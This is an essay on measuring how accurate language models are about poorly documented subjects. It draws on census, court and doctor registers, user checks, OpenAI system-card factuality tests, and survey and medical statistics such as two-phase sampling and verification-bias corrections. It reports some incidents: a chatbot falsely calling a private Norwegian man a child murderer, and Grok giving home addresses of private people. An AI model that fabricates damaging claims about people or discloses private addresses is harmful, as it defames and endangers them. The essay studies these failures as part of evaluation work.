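A national statistics office counts the people in every county, including counties that no journalist visits. If an evaluator takes both the list of subjects and the answers from these counts, every subject has a source, so coverage is 100% and source-selection bias is zero.

*WorldBench* (Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi, 2024) uses 11 World Bank statistics, including population, unemployment and access to electricity. Each statistic covers about 202 countries, which gives 2,225 questions. The wording is the same for every country, so differences in difficulty can't come from a writer asking harder questions about some countries than others. Error is the difference between the model's figure and the official one, divided by the larger of the two. A model that gives a population of 8 million when the official figure is 10 million has an error of 20%.

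The average error of 20 models from 2023 was about 32% for North America and for Europe and Central Asia, and about 1.5 times as high for Sub-Saharan Africa. The 15 countries with the lowest errors were all high-income. Some statistics are easier to guess for rich countries. For example, nearly all rich countries provide electricity to 100% of their population. But the same pattern held when Moayeri and colleagues looked at the statistics one by one, so easy guesses are unlikely to explain all of it.

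About 11% of the responses yielded no usable number, mostly because the model didn't give one. Moayeri and colleagues excluded these responses, which reintroduced some selection. If the models declined to answer mainly for countries they knew little about, the true gap is larger than the reported one.

More recent models still do better on richer places. In *MultiGlobeQA*, models answering from memory scored 1.0 to 5.8 points higher on questions about high-income regions, depending on the model. Giving the models all the relevant facts widened the gap to 4.4 to 9.0 points. But the supplied material contained about twice as many facts for high-income regions, so the result doesn't show how much of the gap comes from familiarity with a region and how much from the amount of evidence about it.

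Registers of smaller places are much harder for models. *LocalBench* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2025) used 34 official statistics for 180 US counties, one third of them rural. Without web search, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 12.8% of the numerical questions right. Search raised GPT-4.1 from 6.2% to 15.5% but left Gemini 2.5 Pro at 12.8%. (The paper's text reports a 5.3-point gain from search for Gemini, but this appears to compare 2.5 Pro with the smaller 2.5 Flash.) The answers were in public tables, so models can fail even on questions whose answers are published.

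The low scores also reflect strict marking. An answer had to be within 2% of the official figure, so a model that put a county's median income at $61,000 instead of $63,000 got no credit. *Is Your Chatbot a Tourist or a Townie?* (Gao and Thebault-Spieker, 2026), a later study with over 12,000 local questions, also found that models had serious weaknesses with numbers when asked structured census questions.

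Sampling from a register can exclude subjects too. Gao and colleagues drew their 180 counties from the 681 that had complete data on all 34 statistics. The United States has more than 3,100 counties, so fewer than a quarter were eligible, and small rural counties are probably the most likely to have gaps in their data. Requiring fewer statistics might have made more counties eligible.

Court records allow a similar test. Dahl and colleagues drew 5,000 decisions at random from each of the three levels of the US federal courts, balanced by year and, for the lower courts, by region. They asked the models for recorded facts, such as who wrote the majority opinion. GPT-4 hallucinated on 58% of the questions and Llama 2 on 88%, with abstentions counted as correct behaviour. Error rates were lowest for the Supreme Court and highest for the district courts. Among Supreme Court decisions, error rates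 were much lower for the most prominent tenth.

The models did worst on the D.C. Circuit of all the federal appeals courts, even though lawyers generally consider it the most influential, so prominence didn't fully explain their performance. The sample covers only decisions printed in the official case reports, and the models had probably read many of these in training. Drawing subjects from a full list prevents the evaluator from favouring famous cases, but the cases on the list are all documented.

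A register can be used to check only a narrow set of questions. Many countries keep a public register of doctors, so an evaluator could choose 500 at random and ask a model where and in what year each one qualified. A village doctor would be as likely to be chosen as a famous surgeon. But the register wouldn't show whether the village doctor was kind to patients, why he moved to the village or what he did after retiring. A model could do well on the questions the register covers and still make up everything else about his life.

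### Asking the person described

People can usually tell at once whether a description of their own life is true, even if nobody has published the facts. In *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, Staufer and Morehouse (2026) built a tool that lets people check what models associate with their names, audited eight models, and ran studies with people living in the EU. In two user studies of the tool, with 458 participants in total, GPT-4o predicted 11 of 50 personal features of everyday people with at least 60% accuracy.

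GPT-4o could have guessed these answers from the names without knowing anything about the people. A first name often reveals someone's sex, and a surname can suggest a first language. On a question with only two possible answers, 60% is not much better than chance. To separate knowledge from guessing, an evaluator could ask the model about invented people with similar names and measure how often those answers would also have been correct for the real participants. Any accuracy above that baseline would then represent the model's knowledge of the participants.

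Some systems can give accurate information about private people. Sherman (2026), writing for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, describes a test in which journalists at the technology site Futurism gave xAI's chatbot Grok the names of 33 people who were not public figures. Grok reportedly gave correct, current home addresses for at least 10 of them and current work addresses for another four. The sample is small, and an address is only one kind of fact, but the result contradicts the idea that a model's claims about private people must be invented. These people probably appear in commercial address databases or on old web pages that a typical factuality test wouldn't accept as evidence, so the test would count them as undocumented.

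Asking people to check what a model says about them introduces its own selection problem. People who join online studies are likely to have a larger online presence than those who don't, and someone with an embarrassing past may decline to take part or deny a true claim. The dead can't take part. Relatives, local historians or an employer's files could fill some of these gaps, and experts could check a random subsample of answers in their own field. All of this costs more than a web search, and questions about private lives require consent.

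Complaints from users are easier to collect but much harder to generalise from. One of the best known concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen from Trondheim in Norway, who asked ChatGPT who he was. Fortune (2025) reported that the chatbot falsely said he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, tried to murder a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children, according to *AI hallucinations* (2025), a statement by noyb, the privacy organisation that took up his case. In March 2025 noyb filed a complaint with Norway's data protection authority, arguing that OpenAI had violated the EU's rule that personal data must be accurate. The Decoder, a technology news site, said it was unclear where the true details came from or why ChatGPT invented the crime.

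Holmen could settle every claim in this answer immediately, but a web-based checker would probably have left the true details unsettled, because web pages rarely give the number of a private man's children. It might have left the murders unsettled too, because no page would have denied them, although it could reasonably have inferred that such a crime would have made the news. If it had settled neither, the answer would not have lowered the model's score under settled precision.

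The case shows that a model can combine true private facts with a serious invention, but it gives no error rate. Nobody knows how many people asked ChatGPT about themselves and got a correct answer or a refusal, and people rarely file complaints about those. By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT had begun to search the web when asked about people, and noyb reported that the chatbot no longer called Holmen a murderer. News coverage has since made him a documented subject, so asking a current model about him would no longer test how it answers questions about people nobody has written about.

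## Sampling and statistical methods that keep undocumented subjects in the estimate

Calling people to check what a model wrote about them costs far more than a web search, so few evaluators could do it for every subject. They can instead call a random sample of the undocumented subjects and estimate accuracy on all of them, provided they have kept a list of those subjects. Most benchmark builders have no such list, because they looked for sources first and kept only the subjects that had at least one.

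### Drawing the sample before searching for sources

Survey statisticians call the list they sample from a *sampling frame*. To measure how accurate a model is for its users, an evaluator needs a log of their questions, in which a question that a thousand people ask counts a thousand times. Sampling from a public register of doctors gives every doctor the same chance of selection, including those nobody asks about. A list of subjects that the model named itself, as in LLMpedia, represents what the model writes when it chooses the topic. A model could score quite differently on each list, so the evaluator has to choose the target population first and then find a frame that matches it.

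The evaluator draws the sample and collects the model's answers before searching for evidence. A subject without a source stays in the sample with its answer ungraded, which makes coverage easy to calculate.

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they test diagnostic methods on samples of patients. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, point out that random sampling needs a complete list of eligible patients, which rarely exists. Many studies instead recruit every eligible patient who arrives during a fixed period, so that the researchers can't choose among them. In an analysis of 31 published meta-analyses, studies that didn't recruit this way tended to overestimate a test's accuracy by 50%. An evaluator without a full log of questions could likewise take every question that reaches one service in a given week.

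### How OpenAI grades real conversations

A company that runs a chatbot has a complete log of what people ask. In the system card for GPT-5, from August 2025, OpenAI used prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and had a grading model with web access look for factual errors. A chart from the card, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, gives these results:

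| | Incorrect claims | Answers with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| OpenAI o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The chart has no figure for claims that the grader could not settle, so readers can't calculate bounds on these error rates.

OpenAI also asked people to judge the claims independently, and they agreed with the grader on 75% of them. According to OpenAI, the grader tended to be right when they disagreed, because it found errors the people had missed. But a 25% disagreement rate is high when the error rates are between 4% and 13%.

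The same card describes a second test, which used public prompts from LongFact and FActScore. The grader could make up to three web searches per claim and answer "true", "false" or "unsure". OpenAI printed the full grading instructions, but its description does not include the share of "unsure" verdicts or the rule for counting them.

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, kept the representative prompts. It also reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking, with web search, had an error rate below 1% in each of five domains: business research, finance and tax, law, academic essays, and news. Most of these domains have plenty of published material, so the result is weak evidence of how accurate the model is about private people or local matters.

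By April 2026 OpenAI was reporting a different test, which measures factual errors in conversations that users had flagged for such errors. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes these conversations as "not a representative slice of all production traffic". The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the same test and warns that the resulting error rates should be much higher than in ordinary use. An October update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), lists flagged conversations as its only test of hallucinations.

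Flagged conversations are useful for checking whether a new model repeats old mistakes, but they can't give an overall accuracy figure because they over-represent errors that users can recognise. A user is more likely to notice an invented career when asking about their own doctor than when asking about a stranger. Flags could therefore bring in some undocumented subjects that a benchmark built from documents would miss.

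The Astra card also reports how often the model reproduces the specific error that the user flagged. This measure could work without any document about the subject, because the user has already said what was wrong. If a user flagged the claim that the village doctor trained in Lyon, a grader only has to check whether the new model repeats it. The method fails if the user was mistaken, and it would miss a different error, such as a false claim that the doctor trained in Paris.

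Evaluators can still sample from real use, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.5. It took conversations broadly representative of recent traffic, had the new model rewrite the last answer, and estimated how often the model produced disallowed or deceptive content. OpenAI warned that these estimates were sometimes significantly biased. One suspected cause, which matters especially for undocumented subjects, is that removing personal details from the conversations may have made some answers look fabricated when they weren't. If a privacy filter deletes the name from a question about a village doctor, the question loses its subject, so even a random sample of filtered conversations may under-represent private people.

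Readers also need to know the sample size. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reported that the hallucination rate in Astra's launch announcement changed from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2% within about a day. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model and the run. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the system card didn't include the number of test items. For a simple random sample, a rate of 4.2% would have a 95% margin of error of about 1.8 points with 500 items and 0.6 points with 5,000.

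### Following up a random part of the undocumented subjects

In 1946 the statisticians Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz proposed that when many people don't reply to a postal survey, interviewers should visit a random sample of them and use those interviews to represent the rest of the non-respondents. Statisticians call this *two-phase sampling*. It costs less than interviewing everyone in person and avoids the bias that could result from ignoring the people who didn't reply.

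An evaluator can treat undocumented subjects as the people who didn't reply. Suppose the evaluator draws 1,000 subjects and checks one claim about each. An ordinary search finds sources for 780, and the model is right about 90% of them. The evaluator then picks 50 of the other 220 at random and searches much harder, by telephoning the people, asking their employers or visiting local archives. The model turns out to be right about 30 of the 50, or 60%. Its estimated accuracy is:

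> 0.78 × 90% + 0.22 × 60% = 83.4%

Leaving out the undocumented subjects would have given 90%, which is 6.6 points higher. The standard error of the new estimate combines the sampling error from the two groups:

> √(0.78² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 780 + 0.22² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 50) = 1.74 points

The 95% margin is 1.96 times this, or about 3.4 points. (This treats the 78% coverage as exact, and allowing for chance variation in coverage raises the margin to about 3.5.) The 50 follow-ups contribute about three quarters of the variance, so adding more follow-ups would improve the estimate most. Following up 100 subjects would reduce the margin to about 2.7 points, and following up all 220 to about 2.2.

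Cost limits how many follow-ups are practical. Professional checking for JSFactCheckBench cost about $7.50 per claim. At that price, checking the 780 documented subjects would cost $5,850. If each follow-up cost $100, the 50 follow-ups would add $5,000. Hansen and Hurwitz also derived the best way to split a fixed budget between the initial sample and follow-ups. With this budget, the best split would be about 735 initial subjects and 65 follow-ups, but it would reduce the margin by only about 0.1 points. An evaluator therefore doesn't need to know the costs precisely to design a reasonable study.

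Some follow-ups will fail. Suppose 10 of the 50 stay unresolved and the model is right about 24 of the other 40. Ignoring sampling error, its accuracy on undocumented subjects is then between 48% (24/50) and 68% (34/50), and its overall accuracy is between 80.8% and 85.2%. Without any follow-up, the overall bounds would be 70.2% and 92.2%, so following up reduces the uncertainty from missing sources from 22 points to 4.4.

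This works only if the 50 remain a random sample. An evaluator who replaces an unreachable doctor with one who answers the phone is again selecting subjects by how easy they are to check. Unreachable subjects have to stay in the sample and be counted as unresolved.

The wording of the checker's question can also bias the answer. Pavlou and colleagues describe how doctors may search harder for disease in a second test if they know the first was positive. A checker who asks a doctor "Did you train in Lyon?" could similarly invite a careless yes. The checker can avoid this by asking "Where did you train?" and then comparing the answer with the model's claim.

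A harder problem is that the two groups get different checks. A doctor knows where they trained, but an encyclopedia may omit it. Suppose the evidence on documented subjects confirms only 90% of the model's true claims about them, and the evaluator counts the other 10% as errors. The estimate becomes 0.78 × 81% + 0.22 × 60% = 76.4%, which is 7 points too low. Following up the undocumented subjects doesn't correct this, but the evaluator can fix it by also following up a random sample of the unsettled claims about documented subjects.

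### Verification bias in medicine

Medical researchers have dealt with a similar bias for decades. To measure how well a scan detects cancer, they compare its results with a biopsy, which is more reliable. But doctors mostly send patients for a biopsy when the scan looks abnormal. *Verification bias* arises when researchers judge the scan using only the patients who had the biopsy.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical example with 500 patients:

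| | Patients | Had a biopsy | Cancer found | Estimated cancers among all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal scan | 100 | 75 | 50 | 100 × 50/75 = 67 |
| Normal scan | 400 | 40 | 5 | 400 × 5/40 = 50 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and *specificity* is the share of people without it who test negative. Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, so its sensitivity appears to be 91%. It was negative for 35 of the 60 biopsied patients without cancer, so its specificity appears to be only 58%.

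The last column applies a correction by the statisticians Colin Begg and Robert Greenes, which assumes that patients who had a biopsy are representative of everyone with the same scan result. This gives an estimated 117 cancers, of which the scan detected 67, so sensitivity falls to 57%. Specificity rises to 91%. The scan was therefore poor at finding cancer and very good at ruling it out, the reverse of what the uncorrected figures suggested.

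Whether an answer gets checked in a factuality test depends on its subject, not on what the model said, while in this example the scan result determines who gets checked. This difference makes the Begg-Greenes correction harder to apply. Some patients with normal scans had biopsies, so the researchers could estimate the cancer rate in that group. A standard benchmark has no grades for undocumented subjects, so the corresponding fraction is 0/0. A random follow-up supplies the missing grades. The formula for 83.4% is the same kind of calculation as the Begg-Greenes correction, with documentation in place of the scan result.

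### When a correction rests on very few cases

Correcting the bias can leave an estimate very imprecise. In the scan example, each of the 5 patients with cancer and a normal scan represents 10 patients. Cronin and Vickers varied that number while keeping the 40 biopsies:

| Cancers found among 40 patients with normal scans | Corrected sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 5 | 57% |
| 4 | 63% |
| 3 | 69% |
| 2 | 77% |
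| 1 | 87% |
| 0 | 100% |

One patient can change the result by more than 10 points in a study of 500 people.

The researchers then simulated a screening programme with 5,000 people, 10% of whom had the disease. They scored the test by the probability that a randomly chosen person with the disease has a higher result than a randomly chosen person without it, and set the true value at 0.750. About 10% of people got the definitive examination, mostly those with high test results. Over 2,000 simulations, the corrected score averaged 0.758, close to the true value, but the middle 95% of corrected scores ranged from 0.577 (barely better than chance) to 0.860. They calculated that such a study was no more precise than one with 100 people who all got the definitive examination.

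Examining more people helped only if enough of them had low test results. When Cronin and Vickers examined 60% of the people but almost none with low results, the corrected scores still ranged from 0.552 to 0.819.

An estimate of overall accuracy is more stable than an estimate of sensitivity. Each of the 50 follow-ups represents 4.4 undocumented subjects out of 1,000, so one changed verdict moves the accuracy estimate by only 0.44 percentage points. Other figures can be as unstable as sensitivity, such as the share of a model's errors that concern undocumented subjects. Suppose a very accurate model makes 8 errors about the 780 documented subjects. The estimated share is then 0% if none of the 50 follow-up answers is wrong, 35% if one is wrong and 52% if two are.

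Rwebembera, Spaziani and colleagues (2026) used a planned follow-up in *Operational performance of the 2023 World Heart Federation screening criteria*. They tested how well nurses with handheld ultrasound could detect rheumatic heart disease, which damages the heart's valves, in Ugandan schoolchildren. Of the 11,198 children screened, all 522 with a positive result had a full examination, as did 3,301 chosen at random within age groups from those with a negative result.

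After excluding children with other heart conditions, the researchers found the disease in 98 children who had screened positive and 24 who had screened negative, which gave a sensitivity of 80.3% among the examined children. But about 7,400 children with negative results had no full examination, and some of them presumably had the disease too. After the researchers estimated how many, sensitivity fell to 60.0% and specificity rose from 89.0% to 96.3%.

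The simple Begg-Greenes calculation, applied to the published counts, gives a sensitivity of about 56%. The difference from the researchers' estimate may be due to age, which their method took into account. The examined children with negative results were older on average than the unexamined ones (12.0 years against 10.8). Both estimates are far below 80%. The corrected estimate is still imprecise (95% interval 46.6% to 73.5%) because much of the correction depends on those 24 children.

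### Weighting the answers that have grades

*Inverse-probability weighting* divides 1 by each graded answer's probability of being graded and uses the result as that answer's weight. In the two-phase example, every answer about a documented subject is graded, so those answers have a weight of 1. Each answer about an undocumented subject has a 50 in 220 chance of being graded, so each follow-up has a weight of 220/50 = 4.4. The 702 correct answers about documented subjects and 30 correct follow-ups then give (702 + 30 × 4.4)/1,000 = 83.4%, as before. Because the evaluator chose the probabilities, the weights don't depend on any assumption about why some subjects lack sources.

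Without a follow-up, the evaluator has to estimate each subject's probability of having a source, usually from characteristics such as occupation. In the earlier example, 560 of 600 politicians and 140 of 400 doctors were documented, so each documented politician gets a weight of 600/560, or 1.07, and each documented doctor gets 400/140, or 2.86. The weighted estimate is again 85%, and it depends on the same assumption, that grades are missing at random given occupation.

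Weighting also requires every kind of subject to have some chance of being documented. Suppose that 150 of the 400 doctors work in villages and that none of them has a source. Their weight would be 1/0, so no weighting can represent them. The 140 documented doctors all work in towns and can reasonably represent only the 250 town doctors. If the model is right about 95% of politicians and 70% of town doctors, it is right about 745 of those 850 people. Accuracy over all 1,000 is then somewhere between 74.5% and 89.5%, depending on how many village doctors the model is right about. The estimate of 85% left out this uncertainty because it assumed that the model is as accurate on village doctors as on town doctors.

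Groups with very few documented members cause a milder form of the problem. If only 2 of 100 shepherds in the sample have a source, each of those 2 gets a weight of 50, and a wrong grade on either one moves the overall estimate by 5 points.

### Filling in the missing grades

*Imputation* predicts each missing grade from what the evaluator knows about the subject and the answer. Filling in a single best guess would make the data look more certain than they are. *Multiple imputation* therefore draws random values from the predicted probabilities, creates several completed datasets and averages their results. A rule by the statistician Donald Rubin gives the variance of that average:

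> Total variance = *W* + (1 + 1/*m*)*B*

Here *m* is the number of completed datasets, *W* is the average sampling variance within them, and *B* is the variance between their estimates. If the predictions are uncertain, the estimates vary more from one dataset to another and the margin of error grows.

Rwebembera and colleagues created 70 datasets, a number chosen to reflect the share of missing results. They used each unexamined child's screening result, age, sex, weight and school grade to predict whether the child had the disease. They acknowledge that their results still depend on assumptions about the missing data. But they had randomly chosen which children to examine within each age group, which makes the assumption that data are missing at random far more credible than it would be in an ordinary clinic.

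An evaluator could likewise use the 50 follow-ups to predict grades for the other 170 undocumented subjects. Without the follow-ups, the evaluator would have to predict from documented subjects alone, assuming that the model is equally accurate about documented and undocumented people with the same recorded characteristics. Creating more datasets wouldn't help, because they would all share the same bias.

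Stahlmann and colleagues report that multiple imputation has proved more robust than correction formulas in small samples and when many results are missing. But both methods need a correct explanation of why the results are missing, which a study can provide by planning a random follow-up.

### Correcting an automatic judge

*Prediction-powered inference*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos, Stephen Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines many easily obtained predictions with a few reliable grades. The predictions can come from a language model that grades answers without documents. Its grades are often too high, so the evaluator uses the reliable grades to measure the model's average error and subtracts that error from the model's average grade.

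Suppose a judge accepts the model's answers about 176 of the 220 undocumented subjects, or 80%. Among the 50 with a follow-up, it accepts 39 answers, or 78%, but only 30 are correct. The judge is therefore 18 points too generous on that sample, and the estimated accuracy on undocumented subjects is:

> 80% − 18% = 62%

Overall accuracy is then 0.78 × 90% + 0.22 × 62% = 83.8%.

The benefit depends on how well the judge separates correct answers from incorrect ones. If it accepted 29 of the 30 correct answers and 10 of the 20 incorrect ones, the margin of error would fall only from 3.4 to about 3.2 points. If it made 4 mistakes, rejecting 2 correct answers and accepting 2 incorrect ones, the margin would fall to about 2.7, as if the evaluator had followed up 100 subjects instead of 50. A poor judge makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because the follow-ups measure its errors.

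This guarantee requires the follow-ups to be a random sample of the subjects that the judge grades. The judge's error is easier to measure on documented subjects, but the judge probably has more information about those and makes fewer mistakes on them. If it overstated accuracy on documented subjects by only 2 percentage points, the same calculation would put accuracy on undocumented subjects at 78% instead of 62%, and overall accuracy at 87.4%.

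### What an evaluation should report

An evaluator who can't do any follow-up can still report what is missing. Pavlou and colleagues recommend that medical studies list unclear test results separately instead of dropping them. They also recommend a conservative score that counts unclear results as errors. In a meta-analysis of heart scans that they cite, this approach gave an accuracy score of 0.93, while other methods gave between 0.96 and 0.99. But Stahlmann and colleagues cite research showing that the conservative score can be badly biased. Reporting the counts separately lets readers choose how to treat the unclear results.

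A factuality report also needs a separate count of abstentions, since models with similar accuracy can have very different error rates. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that gpt-5-thinking-mini answers 22% of SimpleQA's questions correctly and 26% incorrectly, while o4-mini answers 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly.

Here is a complete report for an invented evaluation with one claim per question:

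| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Target population and sampling frame | All factual questions sent to a chatbot in one week, from its full log |
| Questions sampled | 1,000 |
| Questions whose subject has a usable source | 780 (78%) |
| Abstentions | 20 on documented subjects, 40 on undocumented ones |
| Verdicts on the 760 answers about documented subjects | 650 supported (86%), 50 refuted (7%), 60 unsettled (8%) |
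| Random follow-up of the 180 answers about undocumented subjects | 45 chosen: 20 correct, 16 incorrect, 9 unresolved |
| Bounds on the share of all questions answered correctly, before follow-up | 65.0% to 89.0% |
| The same bounds after follow-up | 73.0% to 82.6% |

The first pair of bounds counts the 60 unsettled answers about documented subjects and all 180 answers about undocumented subjects as wrong for the lower bound and right for the upper. In the second pair, each follow-up represents four answers, so between 80 and 116 of the 180 are counted as correct. The second pair is 9.6 points apart, and sampling error adds about 3 points at each end. Unsettled claims about documented subjects account for 6 of the 9.6 points, so the evaluator should look for better evidence on those next.

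An evaluator who published only the settled precision on documented subjects would report 650/700, or 93%. The model's accuracy on all 940 questions it attempted was between 78% and 88%.

Most of the table takes no extra work, because the evaluator already has the counts after drawing and grading the sample. Only the follow-up needs additional checking. Experience in medicine suggests that publishing a guideline won't be enough to make evaluators report the counts. Under the STARD guideline for diagnostic studies, researchers should disclose missing and inconclusive results and explain how they handled them. According to Stahlmann and colleagues, only about a third of the diagnostic studies in one set of systematic reviews from 2005 to 2011 reported inconclusive results adequately.
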